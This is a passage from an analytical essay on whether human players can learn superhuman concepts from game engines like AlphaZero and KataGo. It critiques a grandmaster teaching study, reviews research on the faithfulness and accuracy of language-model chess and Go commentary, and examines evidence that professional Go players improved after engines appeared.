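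On one of the concepts that Schut and colleagues describe as learned, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. In one of the first-phase puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, developing the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, moving the bishop two squares further, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway.

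White seems to have wasted a move, but Black has used one too. The result is the position the grandmaster wanted, with Black to move in both cases, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. This turns out to matter a great deal in one of the lines that AlphaZero examined:

- Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there.
- Black's knight jumps to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen by the bishop behind it.
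- White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures on d4.

White has given up a queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and the pawn captured earlier. White stands better because Black's pawn is on h6 and the black king is exposed. White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7, so the bishop's detour makes the queen sacrifice possible.

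After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever". The player explained that the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's main plans less effective and gives White's pawns something to attack. These are good reasons that any strong player would understand. The quoted comment doesn't mention the queen sacrifice, which is the part Schut and colleagues consider potentially new.

In another first-phase puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and later described the pawn advance as "not natural". In the third phase, the same player found two of AlphaZero's moves, both with a bishop. One forces a black rook to defend passively before White starts play on the other side of the board. The other, played by Black, discourages an important pawn advance by White.

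In both of these moves, as in 9.Bg5, a bishop makes the opponent's position slightly harder to play before anything dramatic happens. But players have long known about restricting an opponent's pieces and provoking weaknesses. Neither third-phase solution, as Schut describes it, involves anything like the queen sacrifice. The grandmaster may have learned when to use these familiar ideas, which would still count as superhuman knowledge under Schut and colleagues' broad definition. With only four puzzles before and four after, the improvement could also be luck.

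### A concept the player did not learn

Another concept involves using extra space to compensate for missing material. In the first phase, White was a pawn down and the grandmaster correctly chose to advance the g-pawn. The grandmaster understood the general plan of attacking on the kingside while Black had no active moves, but missed a queen move that supported it.

In the third phase, AlphaZero again ignored its material deficit and began to push its a-pawn. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could reply with a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed on c5 and kept advancing the pawn, which weakened Black's pawns. Schut concludes that the grandmaster didn't learn the concept and might have needed more examples.

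However, the player had solved the first puzzle before any teaching and had considered AlphaZero's move in the second, so the idea can't have been entirely foreign. The player struggled to judge whether it worked in that position. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes a similar point about the 9.Bg5 puzzle. It questions how much the grandmasters learned about the concepts, and suggests that people often recognise an idea but miss a critical move several turns later. On this view, many wrong answers show that the players calculate less well than AlphaZero, not that they lack its concepts.

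The players' notes partly support this. Schut reports that in the third phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. Schut's explanation is that they had learned the concept but were more comfortable with familiar strategies. If they mentioned AlphaZero's moves just as often before the lesson, they probably already had the ideas, and the lesson may have made them more willing to trust those ideas. If they mentioned the moves much less often before it, the scores may understate what they learned.

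### What else could have raised the scores

The most serious problem is that no group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of prototypes. The researchers had used this control with networks. Prototypes improved the networks' play in random positions too, which gave good reason to expect some general learning in people.

The players might, for instance, have learned that the obvious move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Suppose a player narrows each puzzle down to one natural move and two strange ones, and AlphaZero's choice is always one of the strange ones. A player who picks the natural move half the time and splits the rest evenly will be right 25% of the time. If the player stops choosing the natural move after the lesson and guesses between the other two, the score rises to 50% without the player learning anything about a particular concept. That is slightly more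 than the real improvement, from 25% to 47%.

The researchers' choice of puzzles makes this more plausible. As in the original search for concepts, they kept only positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version, so the solutions were moves that even a superhuman program had learned late. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that top players already look for such ideas all the time and should be harder to prime than weaker players.

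This reply is reasonable for ordinary analysis, but less convincing for a test with an unusual selection of positions. Even these experienced players didn't know before the lesson how often the answers would be strange. The researchers had told them that the positions could be better, equal or worse for the side to move, and that a solution might require calculation or a general plan. The players would have learned much more from seeing 12 or 16 solutions.

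In the thesis, Schut concedes that the players may have learned to look for patterns an engine would consider. Schut responds that they already work extensively with engines, and that such general learning would still be valuable because engines play at a superhuman level. The second point is true, but it supports a different conclusion. If the players only became better at thinking like an engine, the study would show that they can learn from AlphaZero's games, but the concept vectors might have contributed nothing.

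Imitating AlphaZero also doesn't always mean playing better. In one puzzle, Black can force a draw by advancing a pawn. AlphaZero makes this move because it gives the same value to every move that leads to a draw against perfect play. The grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because Black could keep the game going at no risk and hope that White made a mistake. Schut presents another puzzle, a drawn position with several reasonable moves, as a failure of the selection method. A player who learned to choose AlphaZero's moves would score better on puzzles like these but might not win more games.

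Uneven difficulty is less of a problem, because the researchers split the puzzles at random. The third-phase puzzles could still have been easier for some concepts by chance, but the corrected standard error already reflects that. The standard error doesn't account for the effects of order, such as players being more used to the task by the third phase. The marking could also be biased, since someone had to judge whether the players' reasoning was wrong. If the markers knew which phase an answer came from, they might have been slightly more generous after the lesson.

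### Can someone learn a concept without naming it?

In their published comments, none of the players says what connects the puzzles for a concept. The descriptions come from the researchers, who warn that their wording may not fully capture the ideas. They also say it may not be immediately clear what the 9.Bg5 puzzle and its companion with the quiet queen move have in common. In the discussion under *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader said they could find no common theme. Another suggested the theme was sacrificing material to create attacking space around the enemy king, which sounds quite different from the researchers' description. This reader also thought chess concepts are much easier to teach when they have names, as pins and isolated pawns do.

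A grandmaster can learn a concept that has no name. Chess players acquire a great deal of skill from examples, and a grandmaster can recognise a promising attack without being able to list everything that makes it promising. By Schut and colleagues' definition, someone who reliably plays better in the relevant positions has learned the concept, even if they can't explain it. If the improvement turned out to be specific to each concept, it would be fair to say that the method had extracted a skill from AlphaZero.

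It would be a limited kind of extraction, though. ELK requires a report that other people can understand and use, and the grandmasters' improved intuition is not a report. The players could pass it on only through more examples, and they couldn't tell if they had learned a slightly different concept from the one in AlphaZero's activations. A human coach who sets puzzles on a theme can correct such a misunderstanding by explaining the theme, but AlphaZero's lines show only what happens after each move, not which features of the position matter.

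Researchers could test more directly whether a player has learned a concept that has no name. After the lesson, they could show the player two new positions with AlphaZero's solutions, only one of which matches the concept vector, and ask which belongs with the puzzles the player studied. The two solutions should be equally surprising. A player who has learned the concept should choose correctly well over half the time, even if they can't explain why.

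### A study that could separate the explanations

Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and say that statistical conclusions require a larger one. But a larger study with the same design still could not distinguish concept learning from priming.

A better design would teach concept A to half the players and concept B to the other half. Everyone would take the same tests, with puzzles for both concepts, before and after the lessons. Suppose scores rose by 22 points on the concept a player studied and by 15 points on the other. Priming, practice and general imitation of AlphaZero should affect both concepts about equally, so only the 7-point difference would be evidence of learning a specific concept. Averaging over the two groups also removes the effect of one concept having easier puzzles.

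A third group should study positions from AlphaZero's games that are just as difficult and surprising but don't share a concept vector. This would show whether grouping positions by vector makes a better lesson than collecting AlphaZero's most instructive moves. The tests should also include positions where the natural move is best, because players who have only learned to distrust natural moves would start getting these wrong.

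The markers should not know which phase an answer comes from or which lesson the player received. Besides counting the moves that match AlphaZero's, the researchers could measure the centipawn loss of each player's move, which would avoid penalising good alternatives.

The number of players needed depends mainly on how much the third group improves. Suppose everyone starts at 25% and the concept lesson raises scores to 47%, as it did for the grandmasters. If studying the other positions doesn't help, comparing final scores would take about 70 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 12 test puzzles per player, that is six players per group. If studying the other positions raises scores to 36%, so that half the gain isn't specific to the concept, each group needs about 310 answers, or 26 players. Both estimates are slightly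 too low because they treat answers from the same player as independent.

There are not enough world champions for the larger version of the study. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn something beyond it. But an idea that is new to a world champion is probably also new to an ordinary grandmaster, who may just need more than four examples and more than five minutes with each solution.

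## Putting an engine's reasons into words

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles saw its moves and lines but had to supply the reasons themselves. Users of other engines are in much the same position, because these engines output a move, a score and a principal variation but no reasons. A language model can easily turn that output into fluent prose, but many explanations fit the same move, and a fluent one may have nothing to do with why the engine chose it.

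With the bishop move 9.Bg5, AlphaZero provokes Black into playing a pawn to h6. The grandmaster pointed to the drawbacks of that pawn for Black, but someone else could point to the queen sacrifice it makes possible. Both explanations are true, and either might satisfy a strong player. But AlphaZero's choice may have depended on one of these factors, both, or something else in its activations.

An explanation is persuasive if players find it convincing, true if it agrees with the board and a deep search, and faithful if it describes what the engine's own computation relied on. Researchers can test persuasiveness by asking players, as the Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge proposal would, and truth with a checker. To test faithfulness, they have to intervene in the network, for instance by removing a concept's direction from the activations and seeing whether the move changes. An explanation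 can meet one standard and fail another. "This group is alive" is probably a faithful explanation of why KataGo ignores an attack on its ring of stones, but it is false.

For players who want to improve, it mostly matters that an explanation is true. Faithfulness to the engine's actual reasoning matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, where there may be no way to check the answer. Nearly all the research on explaining moves measures persuasiveness or truth rather than faithfulness.

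### Fluent comments and false claims

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) traces automatic commentary back to 2018, when Jhamtani and colleagues trained a system on comments from an online forum. Such a system learns what people tend to write about a move, much as a human simulator would. Later systems also used an engine's evaluations and suggested lines. In 2025, Kim and colleagues added information from inside the engine. Their method ranks 21 concept probes on Leela's activations and has a language model build its comment around the top five. This is a step towards faithfulness, but a successful probe doesn't show that Leela used the concept, and all 21 concepts are human ones.

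A language model also has to understand the position it is describing. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested this in *ChessQA* with 3,500 questions in five categories: the rules, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, judging who is better, and picking the expert comment that fits a position. They can make the last category harder by choosing wrong comments that closely resemble the right one. The models had persistent weaknesses in all five categories. Language models have improved a lot since then. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate Lichess ratings of 2,071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2,730 for the median grandmaster.

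Playing reasonably well doesn't guarantee accurate commentary. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, had six language models explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4 then split each comment into small claims and checked them with chess tools. One comment praised a queen move to e4 for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to enter along the e-file. The move did centralise the queen, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. For 125 of the moves, the researchers also counted how many of an expert commentator's ideas each model mentioned.

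Four of the models wrote comments both with and without access to the tools, which included Stockfish. All figures are percentages:

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
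| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.4 | 30.1 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of how a fluent comment can have little to do with the move it describes. The researchers scored its verdicts on 265 moves, of which 41 were mistakes or blunders. Without tools, it criticised 39 moves, but only 5 of them were among the 41, when choosing 39 at random would have caught about 6. With tools, it caught all 41 and wrongly criticised only two others, but its explanations covered no more of the experts' ideas.

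Asking another language model to grade the comments is unreliable. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier grading method, which gives a language model reference comments and engine analysis but no tools, on 264 comments in which at least half the checked claims were false. It rated 39.8% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Their own checker also makes mistakes. Four experienced players agreed with only 14 to 57% of the claims it passed, so the true error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

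### Good Go moves with bad reasons

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to play Go and reason about it in words. They first used KataGo to analyse 10 million positions and wrote out each analysis in a fixed form, with several candidate moves, their continuations and a final choice. They trained LoGos on these analyses, 100,000 Go comments, and examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. LoGos then learned by trial and error, writing its own analyses. Its reward depended on how highly KataGo ranked the chosen move and how accurately LoGos estimated the chance of winning.

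The larger version of LoGos picked one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of test positions, slightly more often than a network trained to imitate top human players (87.8%). Strong amateurs then judged a sample of its answers:

| | Correct explanation | Ambiguous explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 121 | 60 | 37 |
| Incorrect move | 4 | 1 | 3 |

LoGos chose the right move in 96.5% of cases, but only a little over half of its explanations were correct. Ma and colleagues note that Go has more than 600 terms, some of which LoGos misuses, and that phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence" are too vague to check. The reward probably contributed too, because it did not depend on whether the explanation was true.

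Some of the text may still help LoGos choose its moves. When the researchers trained a smaller version on bare moves instead of written analyses, it stayed below 50% even after the second stage, compared with 88% for the normal method. Writing out candidate lines may help it find good moves, but the written analyses also gave it more information about each position, which could also explain the gap. Neither possibility is evidence that the strategic remarks affect the choice. Even a faithful account of how LoGos chose its move would not give KataGo's reasons, because LoGos learned only from KataGo's outputs.

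*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) runs a more controlled test on a fine-tuned LoGos. It varies the local arrangement of stones and the strategic conditions to see whether the model can still match Go terms to positions and candidate moves. A model that has only learned which phrases usually accompany which moves should do badly on this test.

### Giving a language model the engine's activations

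To build QUEEN, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model directly to Leela's layers, so it can use Leela's activations as it writes. At first they trained only the connection between the two networks, using questions a program could answer, such as which pieces would attack d5 after a certain pawn move. The connected model is much like ARC's reporter, but anyone who knows the rules could answer these questions from the board, so the training leaves out the hard part of ELK.

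The researchers then trained QUEEN on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. QUEEN trained on the merged explanation unless its line of moves contained an illegal move or departed from the original line with a move that Stockfish rated lower. QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's.

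There is good evidence that much of this strength comes from Leela. In a test before the seven rounds, the researchers replaced Leela's activations with a written list of the pieces on the board. The share of tactical puzzles in which the first move was acceptable fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. The language model evidently got information from the activations that it could not work out from the position itself.

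But QUEEN was worse at using chess concepts than at choosing moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for using chess ideas correctly, and gave QUEEN's 2.76 and its own 3.61, although QUEEN is the stronger player by about 600 points. Sol may have favoured its own style, and language models are poor judges of chess commentary. Still, Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge QUEEN's weakness with concepts. Stockfish can filter out bad moves in each round, but an imaginary fork or pin can survive the merging and enter the next round's training data.

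They also worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and make up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN disagreed with Leela's choice 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it also means that QUEEN was not explaining Leela's choice in those cases. Researchers could test whether the text gives QUEEN's own reasons by altering a reason partway through the text and checking whether the recommended move changes.

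In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much Leela's activations add to a written summary of its analysis. They trained two versions of a language model in the same way. Both received Leela's top moves and evaluations as text, but only one also received activations from Leela's second-to-last layer. On an automatic measure of commentary, the version with activations scored 0.75 and the other scored 0.40. Twelve players rated at least 1,700 preferred the comments from the version with activations in 72.2% of 180 judgements, and its advantage was larger for insight than for accuracy.

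S I and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt" and argue that text cannot faithfully convey what the engine represents. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the text it tested was a short list of moves and numbers, which leaves out most of what a good analyst would write. The comments that players preferred were written in ordinary English, so at least some of what the activations added could be put into words.

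### Testing a reason on positions it has not seen

Press and Golubev ask whether the idea in an explanation holds up in new positions. Because their motifs are short programs, they can score an explanation without a human or a language model as judge. They start with 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move keeps an advantage of roughly one pawn and the alternative loses it. Stockfish then plays on to produce three groups of positions:

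- 12 positives, which follow the best move and keep the advantage
- 12 negatives, which follow the alternative
- 8 nearby negatives, which begin like a positive until a weaker move throws the advantage away

All of these positions are quiet, with no check and no obvious capture to come, so a motif can't score well just by matching unfinished exchanges. The language model gets four positives and four negatives, and the test uses the other 24 positions. The motif's generalization score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

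The motif "Black has a pawn on d6", which was also true of a nearby negative, shows why this rule matters. It sounds like a reason, and a language model could easily write a paragraph about how the pawn supports Black's centre. The table compares it with an imaginary motif about the safety of the two kings, using invented counts for both:

| Motif | Positives right | Negatives right | Nearby negatives right | Average | Score |
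|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| One king is safer than the other | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.71 | 0.625 |

An average would rate the two equally. Taking the lowest accuracy exposes the pawn as a side effect of the first move.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, builds its library of motifs over 100 rounds, before it explains any particular move. In each round it rejects the proposed motif $f$ unless

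$$\Delta(f)=\Pr(f\text{ is true}\mid\text{winning})-\Pr(f\text{ is true}\mid\text{losing})$$

is above 0.01. It then takes the winning positions where the new motif is true and finds how many of them also satisfy a motif already in the library. If the overlap with any existing motif is more than 70%, the new motif must have a higher $\Delta$ than every motif it overlaps with, and it then replaces them.

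One candidate, for example, detected certain favourable trades of pieces for pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was ahead in material in all of them. Its $\Delta$ was 0.097, against 0.561 for the existing motif "Net material advantage", so BinProp rejected it. Rejecting such candidates keeps the library varied, but a specific idea can be rejected because a broad one covers the same positions, even if the specific idea would better explain a particular move. This is a serious drawback when looking for new concepts, which may well be specific.

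To explain a move, BinProp checks how well each motif in the library separates the positives and negatives it has been shown. It multiplies this fit by $\Delta$ and picks the top three. These are the average scores, in percent, for three of the eight language models:

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 31.4 |
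| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 14.9 |

BinProp improved the average score of all eight models in chess, Go and shogi, though DeepSeek's gain in chess could be due to chance. Fable 5's score in draughts fell from 35.5% to 24.1%, the only decline. Kim and colleagues' commentary method scored 5.1% on the chess test with Fable 5, but its comments were first translated into code, which may have lowered the score.

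It is less clear which part of BinProp helps. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier motifs or any feedback. Picking at random among motifs that fit the examples worked about as well as ranking them, but ignoring the fit cut one model's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. Most of the benefit probably comes from screening general motifs on a huge number of positions and then checking which ones apply.

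All the scores in the table are below those expected from random answers. Press and Golubev suggest that better selection could help, because the best motif chosen by any of the eight models averages 66.0%. But finding that motif requires the test answers. With up to three motifs from each model, there are as many as 24 to choose from, and if all 24 gave random answers, the best would still average about 60%. The 66.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that the candidates include good explanations.

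### What the players and Stockfish add

Fifteen titled players compared explanations with and without BinProp, which gives some evidence about whether motifs that generalize are also persuasive. Their overall preference for BinProp could be due to chance. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference reached 74.6%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.4 to 94.7%. The players also preferred the explanation with the higher generalization score 60.8% of the time, with an interval of 49.8 to 71.5%. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so a study of persuasiveness needs many more players.

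Press and Golubev also tested whether higher-scoring motifs contain more useful chess knowledge. They drew random sets of ten motifs, fitted a weight to each motif to predict Stockfish's evaluation, and used the weighted sum to choose between two continuations. The choices matched Stockfish's more often when the set had higher generalization scores, with a correlation of 0.66. This is some evidence that higher-scoring motifs are accurate, but the correlation is partly expected because Stockfish also labelled the positions used to compute the scores.

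None of this tests faithfulness. For example, Press and Golubev compared the position eight turns after AlphaGo's move 37 with the positions after the three alternatives KataGo ranked highest, and found three motifs that were present only after move 37. Those motifs may help a player understand the move, but the comparison did not involve AlphaGo's network.

### Strategies as readable rules

A program can also describe which move to play. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) expresses chess strategies as logical rules. Its rule for a fork suggests any move that leaves the moved piece attacking two enemy pieces. The system learns new rules by looking for combinations of such conditions that match the moves in a set of games and exclude other moves.

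Rules are judged by their coverage and divergence. Coverage is the share of positions where a rule applies. Divergence is the average difference, according to an engine, between the moves the rule suggests and the moves actually played. A rule can score well on both even if it suggests bad moves. The system learned its rules from 1,297 moves by beginners, and with Stockfish as the engine, those rules imitated beginners better than random moves did.

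This is a long way from superhuman knowledge. In principle, the same method could learn from an engine's moves, but a rule that predicts those moves may not describe how the engine finds them. The fork rule applies even when the opponent can capture the forking piece. Adding every exception would make the rule more accurate but less readable. Krishnan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether players can understand the learned rules and play better with them.

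### Do machine concepts need new words?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts, even though a long enough description in existing words may exist for any of them. People can't easily think or talk with a paragraph, but they can combine a short word with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Chess players do the same with "pin" and "fork". A new word must also be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative, and the people learning it must be able to grasp the concept.

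They add that familiar words encourage researchers to see human ideas in a machine. If a network has a feature that resembles king safety, giving it a new name reminds researchers that it may differ from the human concept. AlphaZero provides some support for this, since its activations matched Stockfish's formula for threats less closely as its play improved.

Press and Golubev's motifs suggest that new words aren't essential, because a program can define a concept that has no name. The two views are mostly compatible. A name only makes a concept easy to refer to. A program explains it precisely, though it may be impossible to remember. Fable 5's motifs have this problem, because 19 of the 20 combine several ideas. The same motif can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn under pressure, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, so a player who knows only that it is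 true has learned very little. Opus 5 scored almost as well (29.1%) with motifs that mostly contain one idea each.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, said in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Go players now consider a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 reasonable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that the general concept behind the move is still not understood. Both can be right, because existing Go terms can identify the move as an unusually high shoulder hit without specifying when it works.

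In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept. They then ask the model to describe the word. To check the description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measure whether it has the same effect. Some descriptions contain what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people would see as unrelated to the concept but that produce similar behaviour in the model.

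Researchers could run a similar test on AlphaZero's concepts. QUEEN already has special vocabulary entries for squares and pieces, so researchers could add one for a concept and train it on that concept's prototypes. They could then ask QUEEN to describe the new word and give the description to players who had not seen the puzzles. If those players solved more of the concept's puzzles than players given a description of a different concept, the description would have conveyed something specific to that concept. The test would need people, because another language model might respond to a machine-only synonym. It would not show whether QUEEN had learned AlphaZero's concept or a similar one of its own. To check that, researchers could have QUEEN pick new positions that fit the word and see whether they score highly along AlphaZero's concept vector.

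## What players have learned from engines without looking inside them

Players usually learn from an engine by entering a position, seeing which moves it ranks highest, and trying other moves to find out what goes wrong. A modern Go program displays three to five suggested moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely next five to ten moves (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). Shin Jin-seo, who later beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, said that these programs had made it almost meaningless for players to review their games together.

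What players learn from an engine's moves and estimates is the baseline for any method that extracts knowledge from inside its network. Such a method is useful to players only if it teaches them something they can't learn from the moves and estimates, or helps them learn the same things faster. Players already learn useful things without it. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that professionals now study the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero came to prefer, and that these have become normal in top-level Go. If so, part of $M-H$ became shared knowledge without anyone examining the network's internals.

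### Better opening moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, evaluated more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the winning chances after that move and after the one the player made. The quality of the player's decision is

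$$100-(W_{\text{engine}}-W_{\text{player}})$$

where both winning chances are percentages. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the decision scores 97.

The average quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Choi and colleagues found the same change when they used a different engine, Leela Zero, to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance with each move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30%. The number of moves per game that lost 10 points or more fell by about a third.

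Both studies score players with a neural engine, so a player who imitates engines will score better even where the engines are wrong. This probably isn't a serious problem on average, since the engines are far stronger than the players. Game results also provide some evidence. Players under 27 at the time of the break improved more than older ones, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as the younger players gained experience. With controls for ranking and other factors, the increase was 2.4 points, and better opening moves accounted for only about 19% of it.

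### Did novelty improve the moves?

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 12 would score 48. These scores should fall over time as players use up the obvious sequences, and they did for decades, but they jumped after 2016 and 2017.

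The researchers then compared the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves. The table expresses their regression results in percentage points, relative to other moves before the break:

| | Before superhuman Go engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. Because they are still slightly worse, playing them earlier would not by itself improve the average. Each game also has only one new move. If one move in 60 improves by 1.11 points and the other 59 improve by 0.60 each, the new move contributes only 3% of the total gain. The paper's title therefore claims more than this regression supports, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

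More than half of the first new moves come before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game. Most of the "other moves" therefore come later, in sequences that nobody had played before. Their improvement of 0.60 points is better evidence of general learning than any result about the first new move.

### Copying or understanding

Players could have improved by memorising engine moves. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero, and suggest that people copy the machine's solutions and keep using them. Choi and colleagues found that agreement with the engine increased more among younger players than older ones, and that this difference was largest for the engine's first choice (3.1 percentage points)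 and smaller for its top three (2.5) and top five (1.8). This pattern suggests that players learned particular moves, although many professional moves may already have been in the top five, leaving less room for an increase there.

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of the memorisation explanation:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
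- They split the games into blocks of ten moves. Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in moves 1 to 20.
- They looked at replies played just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves. These improved too.
- They counted only first new moves that KataGo would not have chosen. Novelty still jumped.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the records, dated just before the break, so that copied engine sequences would no longer count as new. The jump hardly changed.

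Together, these are good evidence that players did not just recite whole sequences, but weaker evidence that they did not memorise fragments. A Go player can learn a sequence for one corner and use it in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before. A player may also have memorised a move that isn't KataGo's first choice, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another engine's first. Engines also show how to punish common mistakes, so a player can memorise those replies. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, which seems right.

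The results for later moves are less encouraging. Choi and colleagues report that younger players' extra gain over older ones averaged 0.203 points over moves 1 to 30, but only 0.050 over moves 1 to 180. Multiplying by the number of moves gives totals of about 6.1 and 9.0. That leaves 2.9 points for the last 150 moves, or about 0.02 each, a tenth of the gain per move in the opening. (This is approximate, because many games end before move 180.)

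Choi and colleagues suggest that players had more to learn in the opening, where the position is most uncertain, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. The comparison could also miss gains later in the game that younger and older players shared, and even a bad move barely changes the chance of winning once a game is nearly decided.

The most important question is whether the gains persist in positions unlike any the engine has shown the player. None of these studies tests this properly, because a new position can still contain many familiar parts. To test this, researchers could start Go games with a few stones of each colour in random places, so that no standard corner sequence applies, and compare players who have trained heavily with engines to equally ranked players who have not. They should measure how many points each move loses, because this remains informative when one side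 is winning. Chess960 would serve the same purpose in chess.

### Did the engines cause the improvement?

Strong engines became available to almost everyone at once, so there is no clean control group. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but Choi and colleagues date the improvement from February 2017, when an update to a public Go program called Leela made it, by their account, the first available program stronger than the best players. This timing suggests that having an engine at home mattered more than the shock of the match, but AlphaGo's published games also gave players moves to copy, and the two influences are hard to separate.

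Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than professionals. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted far less interest. Both findings fit the idea that people learned from superhuman play. But players from different countries or age groups may also differ in how much they play online and whom they play against.

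*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Shin and others of South Korean Go professionals who had no access to the new engines during their military service. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This may be the best comparison in Go, but the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, so engine access may not explain the whole difference.

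An older natural experiment comes from chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares players in the two regions before, during and after this gap, using data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access to the computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points, enough to raise the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The effect on people who used the computers was probably larger, because the researchers knew only who could have bought one.

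The early machines helped only players weaker than the best computer on sale, and players with few local tournaments gained more. These machines played no better than amateurs, so players benefited from having an opponent that was always available rather than from learning superhuman ideas. Some of what people gain from modern engines may also come from practice, although this is less likely for Go professionals, who already had strong opponents.

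Players with access to chess computers also became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers rarely blunder from tiredness or inattention. People who learn from a machine learn most about the kinds of positions it produces, which is another reason to test them on other kinds.

### More complicated games of Go

An October 2026 study looks at the kind of game professionals play, not the quality of single moves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measure what they call strategic tension, or how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other. They treat the groups of stones and the contested empty areas as nodes in a network. The strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

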